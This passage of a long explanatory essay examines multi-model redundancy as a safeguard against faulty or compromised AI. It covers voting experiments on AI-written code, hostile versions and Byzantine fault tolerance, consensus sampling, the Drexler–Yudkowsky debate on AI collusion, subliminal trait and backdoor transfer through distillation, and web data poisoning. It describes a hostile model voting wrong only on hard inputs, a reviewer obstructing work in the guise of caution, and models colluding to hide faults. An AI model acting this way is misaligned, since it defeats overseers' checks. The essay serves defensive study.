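| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average improvement from a vote of three | About tenfold | About threefold |

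The agents' programs failed less often than the human-written programs in the 1986 experiment, but that doesn't show that AI writes better code than people. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. On average, voting reduced failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed 419 times. Voting helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. At the average failure rate, at least two of three independent programs would fail on the same input less than once in a million inputs, since 3 × 0.000387² is about 0.00000045.

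The published totals are what one would get if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, which suggests that the remaining failures come from a shared fault. In any group of three with at least two of those 18 programs, the vote would fail on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such groups, or 31% of the total, and nearly all the others would never fail. Someone who picked three programs at random would therefore get either an almost perfect system or one with a fault that its vote cannot remove. Picking five would lower the chance of getting the faulty system only to about 27%. A vote among all 48 would remove the fault, because fewer than half of the programs have it.

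The average improvement also owes a lot to one program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, and the average group of three, on the same reconstruction, a little over 120 times. Voting protected well against one unusually bad program and much less well against a mistake that many programs shared. (A program that is bad on purpose raises other problems.)

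### Was the specification to blame?

The main shared fault was geometric. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs tested this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

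Ron and colleagues found faults in nine of the conditions and traced those in two to an ambiguity in the specification, which left open whether a program should test an angle directly or test the complementary angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases under the specification's rounding rule. In their summary, the researchers attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". They class the fault in the circle problem as a coding error, so "hard" describes that problem better than "ambiguous".

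Specifications may cause more shared failures than these two experiments suggest. Both used a specification that earlier researchers had tested and corrected, and few research teams could have one as well tested. Both also defined a failure as a disagreement with a reference program that followed the same specification. If the specification had asked for the wrong thing, all the programs and the reference could have agreed on the wrong answer, and the experiments would have recorded no failure. People often suggest that the shared specification is a major cause of common mistakes, but no known published study tests this, according to The Shape of Code.

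A shared specification is a common cause of failure that using different models cannot remove. One defense is to write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which the developers prepared two independent specifications and checked them against each other before programming began. In another project, one person wrote the specification three times, in three different languages. Knight and Leveson considered those specifications independent only in syntax, since the writer could carry any misunderstanding into all three.

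### Model, language or prompt?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to make versions differ: changing the model, the programming language or the style of prompt. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

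Their main measure is the share of the possible gain that voting achieved:

share of possible gain = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

Reliability here means the share of cases in which every test for a problem came out right. A single program averaged 0.88, a vote of three programs reached 0.90 and a vote of five reached 0.91. The votes of three and five achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows the share for votes of three, depending on whether the programs had something in common.

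| Feature | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the prompt made the least. With five programs from one model, the share was even lower, at 24%. In the Amazon panel of judges, too, rewording the prompt was a poor substitute for asking another model. The comparison is between one model and several, so it doesn't show that the models must come from different families.

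Nogueira and colleagues measured the gain against an ideal in which all tests of a given kind are equally hard, so even teams that worked in complete isolation would probably fall short of 100%, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Comparing the rows with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the ideal. The study is also limited by its selection of models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2 but none of the largest frontier systems. Encouragingly, stronger models tended to fail on different inputs from other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed together.

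Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a mistake. The researchers found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 faulty solutions to one problem, and most of these patterns came from the same error. The task was to work out how values on a grid connect, and several programs used only overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the layout. A laboratory that looked only at test results would have overestimated how diverse these programs were.

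The evidence conflicts on whether writing programs in different languages makes their failures more independent. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. But *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit on some tasks. On a simple number puzzle, when the average failure rate was 1 in 20,000, an AI-written C++ program and an AI-written Java program failed together about 44,000 times less often than one program failed alone. For two AI-written programs drawn from a single pool of all languages, the figure was about 4,800.

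The results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of mistakes. Translating a program into another language may remove a memory or overflow error, but it won't correct a wrong formula. The study of 224 problems is a better guide to what a new project should expect, because Almeida and colleagues used only three small tasks and got their largest figures from pools of nearly perfect programs. They warn that one remaining fault can dominate the result in such a pool.

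Almeida and colleagues also paired AI programs with human programs from an online programming site, written before AI coding tools were common. The table gives the improvement over a single program. The last column shows the improvement that independent failures would produce.

| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
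| 3n+1 puzzle, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors (a divisibility problem), 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human and one AI program did better than pairs from either source alone in almost every comparison. For some groups of programs on the first task, the mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. People and models evidently find different inputs hard. On a third task, more than a fifth of the AI programs failed on nearly all of the 99 tests, while no more than a fifth of the human programs failed on 95 of them. Almeida and colleagues suspect that details such as the exact output format caused the AI failures. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, made AI programs differ more from one another on two of the three tasks but did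 not improve the mixed pairs.

Pairing human programs with those of weaker open-weight models produced an apparent 2.9 million-fold improvement on the first task, but almost all of the pairs' reliability came from the human programs. The study also counts a pair as successful if either program is right. In practice somebody has to find out which one is right, so these ratios measure how often a disagreement could warn of an error rather than how often the system would give the correct answer.

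No combination in the study by Nogueira and colleagues was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Similarly, none of the 11 Codex programs that entered the repeat of the 1986 experiment ever failed. A laboratory that cared only about accuracy, and had measured it well, might reasonably use its best model alone. But if it later lost trust in that model, it would have no other version of the work to compare with the model's.

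### What carries over to research?

N-version design suits research tasks that have a definite output. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a model give fewer dishonest answers. It gives three models the same raw records and written analysis plan, and each writes its own code. The researchers then compare the number of answers left after exclusions, the rate of dishonesty in each group, and the difference between the groups. If two versions produce a difference of 4.1 percentage points and the third produces 6.3, the researchers can check the earlier results to find where the versions diverged. They may find that the third version excluded answers that break off partway, while the other two counted them as honest. In that case, a majority vote would select the wrong result, but investigating the disagreement would reveal the error.

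If the plan doesn't mention unfinished answers, all three models may handle them in the same convenient way and agree on a wrong result. Two researchers could independently write plans from the original question and compare them before any model starts to code. A person could also write one of the versions, since the mixed pairs suggest that a person adds a kind of diversity that another model may not.

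Choosing the comparison points needs as much thought as choosing the models. In the 1986 experiment, the launch decision was the only output that mattered in use, but Knight and Leveson also checked 240 intermediate results. A program can get a yes-or-no answer right for the wrong reason, and a research conclusion such as "the method works" hides errors in the same way. The versions also need an agreed tolerance for rounding. In a forerunner of the experiment, programs that computed essentially the same thing seemed to disagree because they did the arithmetic in a different order.

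Unlike flight control, research can usually wait. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A laboratory could likewise hold back a result until someone has explained the disagreement, so two versions may be enough where an aircraft would need three.

Keeping the versions apart can itself cause errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. A model that cannot get an unclear instruction clarified has to guess what it means. Knight and Leveson's practice of answering questions in writing and sending corrections to everyone is a sensible compromise. It keeps the teams from copying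 each other's solutions, although a wrong answer from the researchers would reach all of them.

Choosing a hypothesis is different because several answers could each be partly right. Asked why the new training method worked, one model might suggest that the trained model had learned to admit uncertainty, another that it now gives shorter answers, and a third that the test questions resemble its training data. Their disagreement wouldn't indicate an error, and if they had agreed, it might only mean that they had learned from the same papers. Nogueira and colleagues ran into a small version of this difficulty and dropped six programming problems that had several valid outputs, because it was hard to say which solutions were correct.

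A vote would also tend to eliminate unusual ideas, including good ones. For hypotheses, it makes more sense to keep every distinct proposal than just the most popular one, because only one model needs to suggest the right explanation. The laboratory can then test the proposals by experiment and have several models write the analysis.

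## What happens when one version is hostile instead of mistaken?

The reliability figures for N-version design describe programs that fail by accident. They don't apply to a hostile version, written by a model that is trying to make the final result wrong. Such a model can choose where to err, so its failure rate in tests is weak evidence about what it will do later.

### One hostile vote among three

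Suppose three versions each answer a yes-or-no question, and the laboratory accepts the majority answer. Honest versions err independently, each on 1% of inputs. If all three are honest, the vote is wrong on about 0.03% of inputs, as calculated earlier.

Now let one version be hostile, and assume the worst case, in which it always knows the right answer and votes for the other one. With only two possible answers, any honest version that makes a mistake gives the hostile one a majority. The vote therefore fails whenever either honest version errs:

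P(vote fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both honest versions err) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99%

This is about twice the error rate of one honest version alone, and more than sixty times the 0.03% rate of three honest versions voting together. Voting is still much safer than using a single version, because the laboratory doesn't know which of the three is hostile. If it picked one at random, it would choose the hostile one a third of the time, for an average error rate of 34%.

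The 1.99% falls a little when the honest versions make some of the same mistakes. The hostile version can decide the vote only when the other two disagree, and they disagree less often when their mistakes overlap. The table uses the four patterns of difficulty from the discussion of Eckhardt and Lee's model, each of which gives an honest version an average error rate of 1%.

| Error correlation between honest versions | Vote of three honest versions fails | Vote of two honest and one hostile fails |
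|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.99% |
| 0.09 | 0.28% | 1.90% |
| 0.49 | 1% | 1.50% |
| 0.80 | 1.12% | 1.20% |

In the last row the hostile version makes little difference, but only because voting had already stopped being useful.

A version that voted wrong every time would be easy to notice. With independent errors, the other two would outvote it on 98% of inputs. It would do better if it could tell which inputs the others find hard. In the third row, 2% of inputs are hard, and each honest version fails on half of them. A hostile version that voted wrong only on those inputs would win three times out of four, including the one time in four when all three versions agree on the wrong answer. It would be wrong on only 2% of inputs overall, which might look like slight carelessness.

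Yes-or-no questions suit an attacker best because any two wrong answers match. If the versions report a number, the hostile one has to give the same wrong number as a mistaken honest one, which is difficult unless it can see or predict that mistake. Otherwise all three answers differ, and the laboratory gets an alarm instead of a false result. This is another reason to compare detailed intermediate results as well as final conclusions.

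Adding versions helps if the number of hostile ones stays the same. With four honest versions and one hostile, the vote fails only when at least two honest versions err on the same input, which happens about 0.06% of the time if their errors are independent. With three honest and two hostile, one honest error is again enough, and the vote fails on 2.97% of inputs.

### How many versions does it take?

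Computer scientists often deal with hostile components by counting them instead of estimating how often they fail. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) calls a failure *Byzantine* if the component can behave arbitrarily and maliciously, perhaps in collusion with other faulty ones. A system tolerates f faults if it works correctly when at most f components are faulty. According to Schneider, one advantage of counting is that it makes this assumption explicit.

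| Type of fault | How the system reaches a result | Versions needed for f faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty version stops, and the others can tell | Use any output | f + 1 | 2 |
| A faulty version may do anything | A trusted counter takes the majority | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| A faulty version may do anything | The parties agree by exchanging unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 |

The threshold of 2f + 1 is consistent with the 1.99% calculated above because it guarantees a correct majority only if every version outside the f faulty ones is right. An honest mistake therefore counts as a fault too. Three versions can withstand one hostile model or one honest mistake, but withstanding both on the same input takes five.

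Schneider points out that a single faulty vote counter can spoil the output no matter how many versions vote. A laboratory should therefore not let any of the competing models write the script that compares their answers, and the script should be short enough for a person to check.

Without a trusted counter, the parties have to reach agreement among themselves. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them, contrary to what engineers had generally assumed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by the same three researchers, presents the problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the lieutenants or the commander himself may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order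 he sent.

Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to obey and attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore send two loyal lieutenants in opposite directions.

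Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two accurate reports of a loyal commander's order, so he follows it. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same reports, so they reach the same decision. The method assumes that messages arrive intact and that recipients know who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. If the generals can also sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the loyal ones can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are.

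AI agents that divide up a job by messaging one another face a similar problem, since a hostile agent could tell one agent that a test had passed and another that it had failed. A laboratory can mostly avoid this by having ordinary software give every agent the same instructions and keep one shared log. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar server system. It uses 3f + 1 machines running generic software to agree on the order of requests, but only 2g + 1 machines to do the work, where the first group can tolerate f faults and the second can tolerate g. This saves money because the working machines cost more, especially if each one needs separately written software.

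*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes building AI systems from modules that check one another in this way, but acknowledges that the approach is "not a silver bullet". Majority voting relies on all the working components giving the same output, as Lamport and colleagues note. That is a reasonable assumption for identical processors with identical inputs, but uncompromised language models often disagree, so a dissenting vote doesn't show that a model is hostile.

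The thresholds also depend on knowing the largest number of versions that could be faulty. If a laboratory plans for one compromised model out of three, but two of them share a lineage and a backdoor, the guarantee no longer holds.

Using more models also gives an attacker more targets. If each of three models had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.7% chance that at least two were compromised, but a 14% chance that at least one was. One compromised model is enough to leak a secret, which is why Yin and colleagues warn that replication usually makes confidentiality worse.

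### Should one objection be enough to stop the work?

Accepting a false result often does more harm than delaying a true one, so a laboratory might prefer a veto, where a single objection stops the work, to a majority vote. The table compares the two rules for three reviewers. Each honest reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of bad work and wrongly rejects 1% of good work, errors are independent, and a hostile reviewer does as much damage as it can.

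| Rule and reviewers | Bad work accepted | Good work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, three honest | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Majority, two honest and one hostile | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Veto, three honest | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Veto, two honest and one hostile | 0.01% | Up to 100% |

Under a veto, bad work gets through only if both honest reviewers miss the fault, so shared errors matter more than in a majority vote. If the honest reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the share of bad work accepted rises from 0.01% to about 0.26%. That is still lower than the 1.74% that a majority vote with one hostile member would accept.

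If any reviewer can stop a piece of work, false alarms increase with the number of reviewers. If each one independently objects to 5% of good work, three reviewers will stop 14% of it and ten will stop 40%. A hostile reviewer could also block everything, which would be obvious, or object only to a few projects in order to slow them down, which might look like caution. The laboratory can limit the damage by treating an objection as a reason for a person to investigate, and by requiring the reviewer to name a fault that the person can check.

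A simple veto doesn't work well for long pieces of text or code, because two models almost never produce exactly the same one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a graded alternative. It takes k models, of which the laboratory hopes that at least s are safe, without needing to know which:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
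2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose one of three models is hostile and the other two are safe. The hostile model would write a certain program containing a backdoor with probability 0.9, and each safe model would write it with probability one in a million. The program's chance of acceptance would be about 1 in 300,000. An output that the three models would write with probabilities of 3%, 4% and 5% would have a chance of acceptance of 0.035/0.04, or 87.5%.

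Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other models do. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat the method. The proof holds even if no one can recognize an unsafe output, which is useful because inspection provably can't detect some hidden messages and security holes.

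With this protection, the laboratory sometimes gets no answer. If the two safe models' outputs overlap by 20%, the chance of getting no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for ten attempts. Ten attempts also raise the limit on risk to ten times that for one attempt. The strictest rule sets s to 1, which lets a single hostile model block every answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have returned a doctored image a third of the time, but their algorithm never returned one. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and answered all of them when allowed four. Both honest sources were the same image model, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained separately. The researchers acknowledge that even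 harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers, and they expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent refusals make the method less useful, and that hostile models can weaken it by assigning low probabilities to safe answers. It proposes a variant that always answers, choosing among the rejected outputs if necessary. The variant therefore can't refuse when the models have little in common, which is when refusing offers the most protection.

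### Would hostile models work together?

The thresholds allow for collusion among up to f faulty versions. They offer no protection if most of the models collude, and a veto fails if all of them do. Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent such collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He made this argument, which rests on six conditions, in *Reframing Superintelligence* and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

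| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Sensitivity to defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Diversity | The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
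| Decisions | The systems interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know how they are placed | They lack common knowledge of their situation |

Drexler thinks that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the last column anyway. Developers already have reasons to use several systems that propose answers and others that look for faults in them. A fixed model that keeps no memory between tasks in effect makes each decision separately, so it can't build trust with a partner or punish a defector.

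The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose each of eleven reviewers would independently join in covering up a fault with probability 0.9. If any one reviewer can veto, the cover-up needs all eleven and succeeds 31% of the time. If a majority decides, it needs only six and almost always succeeds. If the reviewers are copies of one model, their choices aren't independent, and the chance of a cover-up may stay near 90% under either rule. Drexler accepts that for some purposes developers should treat several copies as a single source of information.

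Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from advanced AI, argues that if twenty systems are much smarter than their designers and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect the designers to stop them. The systems might not even need to communicate. Each could predict how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

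Two systems with different goals might still cooperate, because both may prefer an even chance of getting their way to having people shut them both down. Yudkowsky thinks that only exactly opposed goals might give one of them a reason to defect, and that nobody can yet specify a system's goals precisely enough to arrange this. He also thinks it is dangerous to build systems that watch each other for deception, because they have to become good at reasoning about deception and other minds. He would prefer a single system confined to one narrow engineering problem.

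Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so describing a similar arrangement that would fail doesn't refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would need something close to a proof that collusion is unavoidable. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a proof either way. He agrees that systems which don't cooperate are possible, but doubts that current training methods would produce highly capable ones. He can believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect anyone from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that systems with limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defenses.

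Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree in large part because they picture the systems differently. Yudkowsky assumes that the systems have goals beyond their immediate task, that they would gain from a joint plan, and that they can predict each other well enough to rely on it. Drexler sees intelligence as a problem-solving capacity that need not come with such goals. But he has to assume that developers can control what each system learns and whom it can contact, that diversity in training produces real differences in behavior, and that people will act when one system raises an objection. Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Large language models learn from much of the same text, and a team of copies that shares files and messages for days would meet few of the conditions.

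An intermediate view is that large, carefully designed groups could make collusion very unlikely, but that two-player arrangements, such as debate between two AI systems before a judge, will probably fail as the systems become more capable. Collusion is harder in a large group where any member can veto, because every member has to cooperate, not just two. This view still assumes that the limits on communication hold and that the members don't all make the same choice.

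Settling the dispute matters less for some tasks. In certain search and proof programs, an AI system can suggest where to look next while a simple, trusted procedure checks the results. Bad suggestions can make the search slow or fruitless, but they can't make a wrong answer pass the check. This works only where someone can state precisely what counts as a correct answer.

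## Can a compromise pass between models through training?

A laboratory that plans for one of its three models to be compromised needs some reason to believe that the same compromise hasn't reached the other two. The models coming from different companies is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because training can link models that appear unrelated.

### Hidden links between vendors

The simplest link is a shared base model. Developers *pretrain* a model on a large body of text and then adjust the resulting base model with further training, called *fine-tuning*. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it and release the result under a new name. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on text generated by DeepSeek's R1 model.

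That model is also an example of *distillation*, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek included the names of both source models in the model's name, but developers don't always disclose their sources. In a September 2026 advisory, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models, and Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. That would make the practice hard to trace.

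These are accusations, and they don't establish how much of any finished model's behavior came from distillation. But a laboratory that used Qwen to check Claude's work might not get an independent opinion, because Qwen may have been trained on Claude's outputs. Qwen and Kimi might also be linked if both were trained on the outputs of the same third model, even if neither company used the other's model.

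Nearly all developers also train on text from the public web, which now includes a great deal of writing by other companies' models.

### Owls in the numbers

These links are harder to deal with because a student can learn more than its training data visibly contains, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of arbitrary numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical prompt, which gives five numbers and asks for up to ten more. Cloud and colleagues discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but did not have the instruction about owls. When they asked it for its favorite animal, it often named the owl. They called this *subliminal learning*.

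Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why it happens when the two models start from the same weights. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how a model's output on some input changes as its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The part of this change that points along Δ is:

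(ηJᵀJΔ) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights along Δ, and moves it toward them whenever the two outputs differ. This holds for any input, so training the student to copy the teacher's numbers moves it toward the teacher as a whole, including the teacher's tendency to favor particular animals.

If the student starts from other weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer JΔ, so the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't prove that transfer is impossible. The early conclusion that a different base model blocks transfer was based on experiments. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

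### Does a different base model block the transfer?

An experiment from June 2026 supported the early conclusion. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model on each other's numbers. After training with an OLMo teacher biased toward cats, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0% before training. In the other direction, OLMo's rate rose from 1.5% to 1.7%. Tests with dogs and tigers showed no clear gain either. With a copy of itself as the teacher, Qwen named cats 68% of the time.

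Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to reproduce much of that shift. Another model represents cats differently, so imitating the same numbers doesn't make it favor cats. Even within the Qwen family, training models of four other sizes on the seven-billion-parameter teacher's numbers changed their preference for cats by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

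In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer happens between different models. They used Pythia and OLMo, families of small open models whose training is unusually well documented, so they could vary the initial random weights, the pretraining data and their order, and the model's size and architecture. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favorite animal and compared this with the results for control students, which had learned from a teacher with no induced preference.

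| What differed between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median effect in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (two Pythia models) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A different base model weakens transfer a great deal but doesn't block it completely, since every condition produced more successful runs than chance would explain. The medians also leave out the runs that failed to beat every control, which were the large majority when the initial weights differed. There were exceptions, including one run with different weights and a different data order in which the effect reached 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after such long training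 that the students got worse at ordinary language. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters, and the traits were simple preferences for animals, colors and trees.

In a November experiment with larger models, Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The Qwen student named them in 57 to 80%, depending on the training settings. The researchers ran each setting only once, but a smaller version of the experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

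The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues, whose standard setup used 10,000 sequences. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that more data made transfer stronger and more precise. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out above the alternatives for only two of 16 teachers, and a teacher that preferred tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal stood out for 14. A laboratory that tests a small sample of generated data before using the full set could therefore miss traits that the full set will pass on. Dong and colleagues also saw noisier effects between model families.

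### Backdoors, bad habits and token probabilities

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more complex and more worrying than a fondness for owls, using students that shared the teacher's base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher had written. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name from the teacher's training, on 20.2% of those with other women's names, and on none with a man's name or no name. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess passed the habit on through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

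They also taught a Qwen model to count the letters in a phrase, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. In the best version, a Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. A Nemotron student, which was built on a different base model, got 9.5% right, almost the same as its control. Training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 81%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

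Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice. They transferred the French backdoor by training students on the teacher's *token probabilities*, the likelihoods it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Training on sampled numbers alone required 50 times as much data and produced a weaker effect. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different backdoor, which passed weakly or not at all through sampled text but could pass substantially through token probabilities.

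Training on token probabilities may also remove much of the protection that a different base model gives. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students that shared the teacher's base were not consistently more likely to pick it up. This is partly because the training data includes a probability for the word "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference passed once the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

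An outside company that queries a model over the internet usually sees only the text it produces, while a developer distilling its own model also has the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. Distillation therefore passes the most information between a developer's own models.

Whether a laboratory's next model inherits a hidden trait may therefore depend on how the laboratory builds it. If the new version is the old base model with more fine-tuning, data written by the old version can readily pass on hidden traits. If it comes from a new pretraining run and learns only from text, the same data should pass on much less. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) cut the transfer of malicious answers from 30% to 6% by penalizing changes in the direction associated with that trait during training, but this requires knowing which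 trait to look for.

### Preferences in ordinary text

Most training data consist of sentences, not numbers, and sentences can carry a preference to an unrelated model more easily. In *phantom transfer*, an attack published in 2026, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers everyday questions. A filter removes any answer that mentions the preferred subject, and a language model looks for subtler hints. Student models from other families still picked up the preference after training on the remaining answers.

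The transfer probably came from ordinary meaning that the filters missed. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words. In one setting, students trained on data filtered by that model named Catholicism about half as often. Better filters can therefore reduce this kind of transfer, but they help less with patterns in numbers that no reader can interpret.

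Restricting what the teacher may say gives only limited protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favorite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on them still raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11, though the effect for owls was too small to distinguish from chance. A model can also pass on a preference without writing anything, by selecting which existing pairs of good and bad answers a student will learn from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this effect can reach different student models. If a laboratory lets one model filter the training data for several others, a compromise in that model could therefore spread to all of them.

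### Poisoned web pages

An attacker who wants to reach several developers at once can do so more directly by publishing poisoned text where all of them collect their data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of different sizes. About 250 documents worked for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would become impractical as training sets grew.

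This is a common cause in the sense used earlier. The poisoned documents openly contain both the trigger and the response, so models can learn the backdoor without sharing a base model or a teacher. Three models from three companies could all learn it from the same few hundred pages, and a vote among them would fail whenever the trigger appeared.

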